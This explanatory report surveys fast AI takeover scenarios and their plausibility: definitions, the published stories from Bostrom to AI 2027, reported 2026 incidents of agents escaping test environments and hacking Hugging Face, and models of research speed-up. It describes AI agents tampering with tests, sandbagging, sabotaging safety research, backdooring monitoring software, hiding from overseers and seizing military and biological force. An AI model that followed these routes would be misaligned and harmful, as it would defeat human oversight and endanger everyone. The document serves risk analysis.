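# Fast AI takeover scenarios: how an AI might gain control of markets, media and militaries within weeks, and how plausible that is

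## What a fast-takeover scenario is

A fast AI takeover scenario describes how one or more AI systems could go from being a company's product to having more power than any government, with the decisive events taking place within days, weeks or a few months. Researchers write these scenarios as forecasts, fiction or lists of steps, usually to test whether a general claim about danger remains plausible when they spell out what would happen.

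The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 speech that intelligent machinery could one day "take control", according to CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. Events in 2026 gave this idea new urgency. In July, AI systems under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports.

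### The basic terms

This report uses the definition of takeover from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth the way humans do now. Anyone trying to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

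Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would count the loss of self-determination as a takeover even if everyone lived. Damage alone is not enough for a takeover. If AI systems shut down a country's power grid for a week, and engineers then restore the grid and delete the systems, the country has had a disaster but people still control it. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses the harsher word "defeat", meaning that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

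An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. A swarm is many agents working at once and coordinating with each other. One example is the July attack, in which, according to CBS News, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed test environment, worked together through a secret message board and overwhelmed Hugging Face's defences.

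A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. In the usual example, a company wants software that works, so it rewards a coding system whenever its software passes the tests, and the system learns to tamper with the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to talk of "rogue AI" because the agents in the summer's incidents did exactly what their training had rewarded (quoted in Gulf News). This is a fair correction to anyone who imagines a machine mutiny, but it doesn't show that the agents were aligned, because rewarding one thing while wanting another is a standard way to produce a misaligned system.

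Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, such as mathematics, trial law and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Christiano said in his second lecture that four more years of progress at the pace since 2018 could produce billions of systems of roughly this kind, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

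Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reference page *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it is fast. Takeoff could be fast if there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Scott Alexander's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which early coding assistants speed up research a little, later systems speed it up more by picking good settings for the next model, and near-human systems eventually do the vast majority of the work.

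A takeoff is not itself a takeover. AI could race past human ability and go on doing what people ask.

Hard power is the ability to compel people by physical force. Someone who owns a bank and a television station can pay or persuade people to do what he wants, but the police who can arrest him have hard power. A related term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a lead large enough to give one actor complete control over the world. A state with a modern air force would come close to having one if every other state still fought with muskets.

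### The steps that most of the stories share

Writers disagree about nearly every detail, but most of them take their AI through some version of the following.

1. AI capability jumps. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and comes out of the process strongly superintelligent. Karnofsky thinks that merely human-level ability would do, if there were enough of it. By his estimate, the computing power that a developer used to train its first human-level system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, or something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. (The estimate rests on assumptions about a system built around 2036, so only the rough size matters.)
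2. The AI has goals at odds with people's.
3. It spreads beyond its developer's control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, sketched how in the same Gulf News report. The system finds a way to run on a cloud company's machines, where it either pays its own bill or hides from whoever does, and the developer can no longer unplug it.
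4. It gets money, through trading, paid work or theft.
5. It gains influence over opinion and over officials. This can start small. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of paying a stranger on the internet to do a task without revealing what the task is for. Karnofsky adds blackmail, and also sincere offers of better treatment later in return for help now.
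6. It acquires physical force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, sorts the possibilities into taking over the weapons that militaries already have, building new ones, and getting commanders to stand down. MIRI puts more weight on biology and on tiny self-replicating machines, which would need no army.
7. People respond too late. Karnofsky compares this to civil wars, which have warning signs, but in which people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

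Some scenarios skip steps, such as one by Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Her version, quoted by Steckler, needs little money or propaganda. A swarm of AIs gains control of the AI company and of the next AI systems, at a time when governments and militaries may already depend on those systems for everything. *Експерт от OpenAI*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarises Christiano's first lecture, in which the takeover snowballs from one company to the internet, then to other organisations and human helpers.

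The evidence for the steps is uneven, even for the spread beyond the developer's control, which sounds like the most familiar step after the summer of 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that news reports tend to conflate. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of test environments. As far as Sourbut knows, they have not yet escaped fully or infiltrated an organisation as insiders, and a takeover would probably need at least one of those two.

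Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, objects more generally to the chain of events. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks the worst cases are improbable by default because so many events would have to fall into place. This seems right about any one detailed scenario. The objection is weaker against the scenarios taken together, partly because the routes are substitutes for each other (an AI that can't build weapons might still bribe someone who has them) and partly because an AI able to manage one difficult step is more likely to manage the next.

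Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI has hostile goals and asks what would happen then, and the rest of this discussion does the same. The case for expecting such goals starts from training. Christiano argued in an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that developers reward the results they measure, so a system can gain by corrupting the measurement. A mild form of this is faking a log, and the extreme form is removing the humans who could later correct the score. Penalties might teach the system to behave or might teach it not to get caught, and he finds it unclear which. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, responds in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) with several ways the process could stop short of a takeover attempt. For example, the AI might collect its reward and want nothing further, or decide that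 the risks were too high. An AI that might well fail also has to compare the gamble with what it could get by cooperating, so hostile goals alone don't mean it would try to take power.

### Three clocks

"Within weeks" can refer to three different lengths of time, and people who argue about fast takeover are often timing different things.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. During the covert phase, which Bostrom calls the covert preparation phase, the AI gathers resources unnoticed. In his account, it also hides its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. The open phase starts when the AI acts openly against people and ends when they can no longer reverse the result. A takeover counts as fast if its decisive part is too short for institutions to respond in their usual way. In most scenarios, that part is the open phase.

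A fast takeover could follow a long period of preparation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile superintelligence might spend years or decades building up its position, since it may be immortal and would meet little opposition. MIRI also expects the AI to stay hidden until it is confident of winning, but thinks that everything after that could happen extremely quickly. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it in the meantime, or a rival AI may act first.

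A takeover can happen within days even if the AI progress and preparation behind it take years. In one hypothetical case, AI improves steadily from 2028 to 2042. Over those years, ports, electricity companies and several defence ministries hand their scheduling, repairs and drone control to systems from a single developer. From 2036 onwards, copies of the system plant small faults in the maintenance software and rent servers through firms that don't check who the client is. In 2042 the ministries decide to change supplier. Nine days later, fuel deliveries have stopped, most military aircraft cannot fly, drones are guarding the data centres, and the governments have given up trying to regain control.

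In this scenario, the takeoff took fourteen years, the covert phase six years and the open phase nine days. The takeover was fast, but there was no intelligence explosion. Even a convincing argument that AI research cannot speed up very much would therefore not rule out such a takeover. The scenario also gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in capability, however plausible it is.

Christiano's earlier talk describes a similar scenario. He imagines AI systems that already run warehouses, factories and most trading, write most code, would fight any war, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He worries more about many of these systems failing at the same time than about a single machine outwitting everyone. On this view, a slow takeoff can shorten the open phase because AI already runs so much by then. Steckler comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about a slow takeoff. He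 argues that militaries take a very long time to change how they fight, and that the world would become more alert to the risk in the meantime. Which of them is closer to the truth probably depends on what people do with the extra years, particularly whether they keep the ability to run things without the AI.

Real incidents provide only weak evidence about any of these timescales. According to Christiano's account of the summer's events, as relayed by 24 Chasa, OpenAI's agents had practical control over parts of OpenAI's internal systems less than a week after they went after Hugging Face, and could give themselves high marks. That is quick, but the agents stood to gain only test scores, and no military was trying to stop them.

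### Gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups

In gradual disempowerment, unlike in the invented case above, humans lose influence bit by bit and no AI ever attacks them. Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* starts from a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which people hand big parts of the economy to millions of near-human AI assistants. One can imagine wages and votes then counting for a little less each year, without any AI having planned it.

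In an AI-assisted coup, a person ends up in control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power, which Davidson discusses in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). Such a coup could use the same money, persuasion and force as an AI takeover, but the AI might be doing exactly what the plotters want. Making AI more obedient would therefore not prevent the coup and might even help them.

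## How the best-known scenarios tell the story

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with one of the most detailed takeover stories. It starts with the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a large company, using an AI called Prometheus to gain power for the team. At first Prometheus is worse than people at many things but extremely good at programming AI systems. It spends a day redesigning itself, and by the evening the team is running the tenth version.

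The team first has Prometheus do small online jobs that companies pay people a few cents to do. Prometheus then makes animated films and series, and later designs products that the team sells through front companies. The team uses the profits to set up news channels, which win people's trust with good reporting before they begin to shift opinion. Voters come to favour open borders and smaller armies, the team's preferred politicians win elections, and eventually one alliance governs the world.

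This is closer to an AI-assisted coup than to an AI takeover, because the Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and decide what it works on. They don't let it make computer games, since it might hide something in the code. Later in the book, Tegmark asks how Prometheus might get out, for instance by manipulating one of its keepers. It could then use money, media and politics to gain power as the Omegas did, but for its own purposes.

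Bostrom had written a sparser account three years earlier, in *Superintelligence*, with four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over that work and acquires what Bostrom calls superpowers, in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. A covert preparation phase follows, and then an overt implementation phase, which might open with a strike by weapons that the AI has invented and secretly put in place. Bostrom also mentions manipulating financial markets, biasing the flow of information, hijacking politics and hacking existing weapons. He suspects that these would be needlessly slow for a machine that can build its own tools, so he treats the route through markets, media and militaries as a fallback.

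The story with the shortest timetable is *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. A researcher starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. By three in the morning, the program has worked out that it is a program and that people are training it to collect reward. It has also read an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on its makers. It starts to suspect that it might be Clippy, and calculates that an AI in control of its own score would collect far more reward than an obedient one. It breaks into a badly coded website and copies itself out.

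On Friday Clippy exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency. On Saturday it spends the proceeds on rented computers, using synthetic faces for video calls with sales staff. By Sunday it has found a bug that lets it into about a billion devices. On Monday its copies smear the security researchers studying the outbreak, feed personalised propaganda to everyone they can reach, and use hijacked drones to attack a government supercomputer whose own AI has raised the alarm. On Wednesday people understand what they are facing. On Thursday they shut down large parts of the internet, but by then Clippy has finished training a much larger successor, and within a month it has won.

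### AI that people have already put in charge

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, described a less dramatic route to takeover. He starts with computer security, because every tool for controlling an AI, including the software that retrains and monitors it, runs on computers. AIs that help write this software could leave backdoors for themselves. They could then take over the servers they already run on, without having to escape, and keep sending their owners good reports. Shulman thinks people could lose control for good at this point without noticing.

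If the AIs wait to take over, people build robots, factories and automated armies for them because each country fears falling behind. The takeover then consists of those armies ignoring orders. If the AIs move early, they have few machines and must rely on methods that require more knowledge than equipment.

Stolen money could pay human helpers, though Shulman says tens of billions of dollars won't buy "a nation-scale military". He puts more weight on an AI combining the threat of an engineered disease, which might make governments hesitate to destroy the data centres, with offers of technology to countries that are behind. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the people fighting the Aztecs were local allies. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman replies that each government would know another might take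 the deal.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. By autumn 2027 a model called Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its research. It has developed its own goals and sabotages the safety research that might expose them.

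Agent-4 comes under suspicion when testers add random noise to it and it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Someone leaks the resulting memo to the New York Times. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

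Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and it gets what it wants mostly by giving good advice and trading favours. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the two AIs, though humans think it will serve the two countries. In mid-2030 it uses biological weapons that kill most people within hours of being triggered.

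*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) uses many of the same elements on a shorter schedule. Its AI, U3, emerges early on from a loop of self-improvement and automates its developer's research. Staff worry that they can't follow its reasoning, but the company is in a race and largely ignores them. U3 pretends to cooperate until it controls the company's computers. It then spreads in secret, uses false intelligence to push the great powers into a war, and finally attacks with biological weapons. A few people survive under its control.

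In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reverse the usual order by having the AI gain power before it becomes vastly superintelligent. Their fictional company, Galvanic, lets a new model called Sable think about hard mathematics for most of a night on 200,000 chips. Sable remembers what it learns and reasons in a form that people can't read. It concludes that it wants things Galvanic would not approve of, and works out how to keep wanting them after the next round of training. Once Galvanic releases it to customers, Sable copies itself to outside computers, gets money and recruits human helpers. It puts off building a smarter successor because the successor might not share its goals. Instead it releases a disease that causes cancers, and people hand over more and more computers, laboratories and robots to AI in the hope of treatment.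 By the time Sable becomes vastly superintelligent, humanity can no longer stop it.

Christiano's version from November 2026 has less plot and starts from a real event, the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. According to the introduction to his lectures, the main things missing were agents that saw humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over fully. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a similar incident with a far more capable model, which he called GPT-10. The agents would again start by trying to secure a high score. Mowshowitz summarises the argument on his blog TheZvi: the company might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive the attempt, and the incident could snowball.

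In his second lecture, Christiano argued that such AIs might win because they would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He also argued that shutting them down is harder than it sounds. According to BetaKit, one reason people might keep using AI they don't trust is that going without it is also risky when other companies and countries are using it.

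| Scenario | Markets | Media and politics | Military force | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Earns or steals money for computers and helpers | Manipulates its keepers | New weapons, placed in secret | Trust an AI that behaves well |
| Tegmark | Online jobs, films, inventions | News channels, then elections | Almost none, as voters choose smaller armies | Run the plot, then vote for its candidates |
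| Gwern | Cryptocurrency theft, rented computers | Smears, impersonation, propaganda | Hijacked drones, then tiny machines | Sleep, argue online, double-check the alarm |
| Shulman's Patel interview | Theft to pay helpers | Threats and deals with leaders | Disease as a threat, human allies, automated armies | Race each other and accept deals |
| Clymer | Commercial rivalry speeds up development | False intelligence | A war between states, then disease | Ignore warnings because of the race |
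| *AI 2027*, race ending | Profitable products, trillions in investment | Advice and lobbying | AI-run arms build-up, then disease | Vote narrowly to continue |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Theft and paid work | Recruits human helpers | Disease, later robots | Give AI more resources to fight the disease |
| Christiano | Little detail | Persuasion and manipulation | Hacking, drones, robots, new weapons | Keep using AI because rivals do |

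The last column matters as much as the AI's abilities. In Gwern's story, the supercomputer's AI tells the staff to push the red button, and the managers rerun the whole analysis because they aren't authorised to push it. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same point as the race ending, with the same misaligned AI, but humans stay in control because the committee makes a different decision. In the race ending, Agent-4 wins because people who could have stopped it in October 2027 had reasons to keep going.

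### Do any of them fit into weeks?

| Scenario | The AI at the start | Takeoff | Covert phase | Open phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Can improve itself with human help | Days in his fastest case, years in slower ones | No dates | No dates, but might open with one sudden strike |
| Tegmark | Weak overall, superb at programming AI | About a day to the tenth version | Long enough to build media companies and win elections | None in the main version |
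| Gwern | A fairly small experimental model | About a week | Five or six days | About three weeks |
| Shulman's Patel interview | Able to do most or all AI research | Already under way | Short, or as long as the robot build-up | Drawn out if early, almost immediate if late |
| Clymer | Early models that can use a computer | Well under two years | Within the two years | The last part of the two years |
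| *AI 2027*, race ending | Coding agents | About two years | Autumn 2027 to mid-2030 | Hours for most people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Very strong at research, not yet vastly superhuman | Mostly after humanity has lost | Most of the story | No clear starting point |
| Christiano | Much more capable than the systems of 2026 | Possibly about a year | Not required | No dates |

Only Gwern's story fits everything into about a month. Bostrom's phases could fit too, but mainly because he gives no dates for the later ones. Gwern's story includes the arithmetic behind its short timeline.

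The original experiment ran for a day on 4,096 specialised chips, each as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices, for a total of about 33,000 device-days. Clippy later controls a billion devices and can use half of them for research. Over a week that makes 3.5 billion device-days, or roughly 100,000 times as much computing as the original run. The original used perhaps a hundredth as much computing as the largest training runs of its day, so Clippy has about 1,000 times as much as any of those runs used.

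The arithmetic is correct, but a billion devices scattered across the internet are badly suited to training one large model, because the parts of the model have to exchange data constantly. Gwern acknowledges that the training would normally take so long that people would shut it down first. In the story, Clippy then discovers a better training method and finishes decades of training in days. The story also depends on luck, since the first model makes a breakthrough that was unlikely at its small size, nobody is watching the logs, and the right software bugs turn up at the right moment.

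This story, the fastest of these scenarios, is also hard to cite as evidence that takeovers would be fast, because Clippy hurries by mistake. It can't tell whether anyone has noticed its escape, and it fears that a hunt has already begun. According to the narrator, if Clippy had known that nobody had noticed, it would have had better odds lying low for years or even decades.

Most of the other scenarios take years, apparently because they describe more of the physical work. In *AI 2027*, an AI far beyond any human genius still spends 2028 and 2029 building factories that build robots. *AI 2027* assumes that an economy of such factories would double in size in about a year if it had to support itself, and somewhat faster if it could trade with humans. The scenario needed some number, but this one could be too high or too low, and *AI 2027* discusses the possibility of much faster doubling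 later on. Gwern covers the equivalent step in a few paragraphs about tiny self-replicating machines. A scenario can span a very short time if it doesn't have to specify how long it takes to build things.

A timescale of weeks is much easier to defend for the open phase of a takeover. Shulman's disobedient army needs no time at all, and the killing in *AI 2027* takes hours. But by then the humans have already lost. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, two and a half years before anyone dies. If a takeover happens when people can no longer stop the AI, the decisive part of this one lasts two or three months, from the committee's vote in October to the end of the year, and looks like a period of prosperity to nearly everyone living through it.

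Christiano's timeline to a possible takeover is shorter than most of these. According to TheZvi, he told Patel that ten years of AI progress might happen in one, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says AI systems that humanity would find very hard to beat might be six to 18 months away. These are estimates of when a takeover could begin, not how long it would take.

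### Why the authors choose one path

A scenario that describes a single path in detail will get most of the details wrong. The *AI 2027* team call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They did it anyway because they found most claims about the future too vague to argue with. A concrete story forces the author to decide who is involved and what they know, and lets readers check years later who was right.

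The authors wrote one period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the result away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They did have an outcome in mind for the slowdown ending, which they found harder to write.

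The scenarios differ more in their stated purposes than in their plots. Clymer says that his story is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be as fast as he depicts. He presents it as one of the worst futures he still finds plausible. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, but describes one possible future among many. Lifland and his co-authors add that they aren't trying to bring that future about and hope it doesn't happen. Gwern wanted to stretch readers' imaginations by building a very fast takeoff using only effects that researchers already knew about in 2022.

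Policy institutes tend to publish several scenarios rather than one. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly because they are thought-provoking, so that officials can test a policy against several futures. This is a sensible use of scenarios, but five short sketches give critics less detail to examine than one long story would.

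The drawback of a single path is that readers remember it as a forecast. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AI that matches people at most work, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* also says that the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many people had missed the research supplements on computing power, AI goals and security, which in his view make the scenario more than a cool story.

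All of the scenarios leave things out. Some details would be dangerous to print, some are unknown, such as which software bug an AI would find, and others are omitted to avoid losing sceptical readers. *AI 2027* says a superintelligence might be able to talk people into almost anything, but leaves this out of its story because it is uncertain. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

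### The argument that a superintelligence would find a better plan

If a reader objects that Clippy's raid on the cryptocurrency would have set off alarms, or that a general would have refused to connect the drones, the author can answer that a superintelligence would see the same problem and do something else. Bostrom makes it a rule of his scenario that the AI does not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess as an example. A person playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but can't predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program.

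This is partly right. An implausible ending in one story isn't a good reason to feel safe, because a flaw in one plan doesn't show that every plan is flawed, and the person looking for flaws is less intelligent than the imagined planner.

The argument shows only that the AI's plan would be at least as good as the one in the scenario, not that any available plan would be good enough. Even the best chess program can't win with only a king. We are confident that chess programs will beat people because both sides start with the same pieces and the programs have won repeatedly. An AI in a data centre that depends on people for electricity and spare parts starts with very little. The scenario was supposed to help us work out how far skill can make up for that, and saying "it would think of something" doesn't answer the question.

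Patel put the chess argument to Shulman, who didn't accept it as a reason to be vague. Shulman said that if a takeover is quite likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch several ways it could happen. Even in chess, a weaker player can understand that masters first build a strong position and later use it to capture pieces. Similarly, someone who can't predict an AI's exact moves can still consider how much it could gain from hacking, robots and bargaining if it were only as good as the best humans. Any abilities beyond that would strengthen the case.

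This seems like the right standard, and the scenarios meet it unevenly. Getting money meets it easily, since North Korea already steals cryptocurrency to fund itself. Gaining ordinary political influence also meets it, as the lobbyist comparison suggests. Developing weapons is more doubtful. Shulman acknowledges that the Soviet biological weapons programme had something like 50,000 people and did not develop very much with the technology of the time. He thinks modern biology and vastly more research effort would change that. He may be right, but this part of the scenario depends on the AI being much better than people have been. The same is true of the robot factories in *AI 2027*, and even more so of Gwern's tiny machines.

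*AI 2027* makes a version of the chess point when its AIs overtake the best humans. It continues anyway, because a story that stopped there and declared that the AI finds a way to win would lose much of its value. Christiano's account has a different gap. It starts with agents cheating on a test, which needs no superhuman invention, and ends with humanity unable to recover. The difficult part is explaining how an incident inside one company grows into that. Zvi Mowshowitz identifies this step as one on which many people's view of the whole argument depends, and he doubts that they believe it.

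## The jump in capability: whether AI research can speed up enough

Most takeover scenarios require an AI far more capable than any that companies sold in 2026. They usually attribute this capability to an intelligence explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. For decades people could only argue about whether this process would speed up or stall, but by late 2026 they also had something to measure.

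### How the loop works

An AI researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way of rewarding a model during training. She codes it, tests it on a small model and studies the results. Most changes don't help. Her company puts the useful ones into its next large training run, and its researchers use the resulting model to help with the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

This help was small at first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how early chatbots wrote snippets of code, which staff copied into their own files. Coding agents later wrote and edited whole files by themselves.

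If AI could do everything a researcher does, a company could do more research by running more copies of it instead of hiring people. Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought thinks perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive today's biggest advances, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers at that level.

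Better software would then add AI researchers. If someone finds a way to run an equally capable model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. People who model the loop count this as a doubling of software quality, meaning the amount of useful work a company gets from a fixed set of chips.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But chips take months to make and data centres take longer to build, so a jump within weeks would have to come mainly from software.

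Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the question as whether better AI researchers will speed up progress more than harder problems slow it down.

### A simple model

Nine economists worked through a series of models of this contest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a research note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them ask whether the rapid progress of the past five years is about to accelerate. The simplest model depends on only one number, the returns to research, or r. This is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever put into the problem) doubles.

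Suppose r is 1 and people have so far put in 1,000 researcher-years. Doubling the quality of the software takes another 1,000, and the doubling after that takes 2,000. But once AI does all the research, the first doubling also doubles the number of researchers, so the second takes the same time as the first even though it requires twice as much work.

For other values of r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before it, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. Dividing the work by the number of researchers shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is above 1 when r is below 1, so progress slows down, and it is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress speeds up.

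The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months. The numbers are illustrative, because no company has a fully automated research lab in which to time the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | About 6 doublings in five years, and slowing |
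| 1 | The same | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 15 doublings in five years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | After about 19 doublings and 33 months, a doubling takes two weeks |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | After about 7 doublings and 12 months, a doubling takes two weeks |

Even when r is 2, the first three doublings take almost nine months, so an explosion of this kind looks like fast but ordinary progress for most of its duration.

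The r = 1.2 row also requires AI software to have much more room for improvement. Nineteen doublings would make it about 500,000 times as good, compared with about 130 times for the seven doublings at r = 2. Nobody knows whether software could improve that much on the same chips. If it can't, the loop at r = 1.2 will run out of improvements before it reaches a pace of weeks.

Because the model keeps r constant, it also produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, a little under 37 months at r = 1.2 and under 14 months at r = 2. This is impossible, and in reality r would fall as researchers approached the limits of what software can do.

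It leaves out other things that matter on a timescale of weeks. It assumes that AI already does all the research at the start, and that a million researchers get a million times as much done as one, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also leaves out the time it takes to train a model. If a company needs two months to train a new model, its AI researchers can't use a new one every two weeks, however good their ideas are. They could still make other improvements in the meantime, for instance to the tools the model uses or how efficiently it runs.

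### Estimates of r

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research institute Epoch AI, set out ways to estimate r from the history of software. Epoch estimates r at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. By these estimates, the loop would have slowed down in chess and sped up in computer vision.

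*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before at 0.4, and about three-fifths as long at 3.6.

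Davidson and Houlden ran a more elaborate model many times with different assumptions. They estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. Many of the assumptions are judgement calls, so these percentages are closer to the two researchers' considered beliefs than to measurements. But Davidson and Houlden take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and even they think ten years of progress in one year is unlikely.

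The historical estimates share a weakness because the number of people working on AI software and the number of chips they had for experiments both grew. An intelligence explosion in software would mean adding researchers without adding chips, and those researchers would achieve less than the estimates suggest if much of the past progress came from having more chips.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

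A company with a million AI researchers would have to split the limited number of chips in its data centres between running the researchers and testing their ideas. Most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power, is

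pace of research = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is research labour and C is computing power, both measured against today's level. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the pace of research depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, infinitely many researchers would only double the pace. At 0.7 the ceiling is about 5 times today's pace, and at 0.83 it is about 30 times. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. A fairly small difference in σ can therefore change the forecast from a modest speed-up to an explosion.

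Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can replace computing power quite easily, which would let the loop continue. In another version, which accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as AI models do, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and the loop would stall.

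The difference between the two results depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest in existence, a useful experiment takes more computing power as AI advances. AI researchers run both kinds of experiment, and data from four companies can't show which would matter more in an automated lab.

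Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop the loop at the start. He pointed out that the low estimates of σ come mostly from ordinary industries, and that able researchers with plenty of time could design smaller experiments, drop failing ones sooner and learn more from each. This argument is reasonable for the first few-fold speed-up but harder to rely on for a fiftyfold one, because by then the researchers would already have made the obvious efficiency gains.

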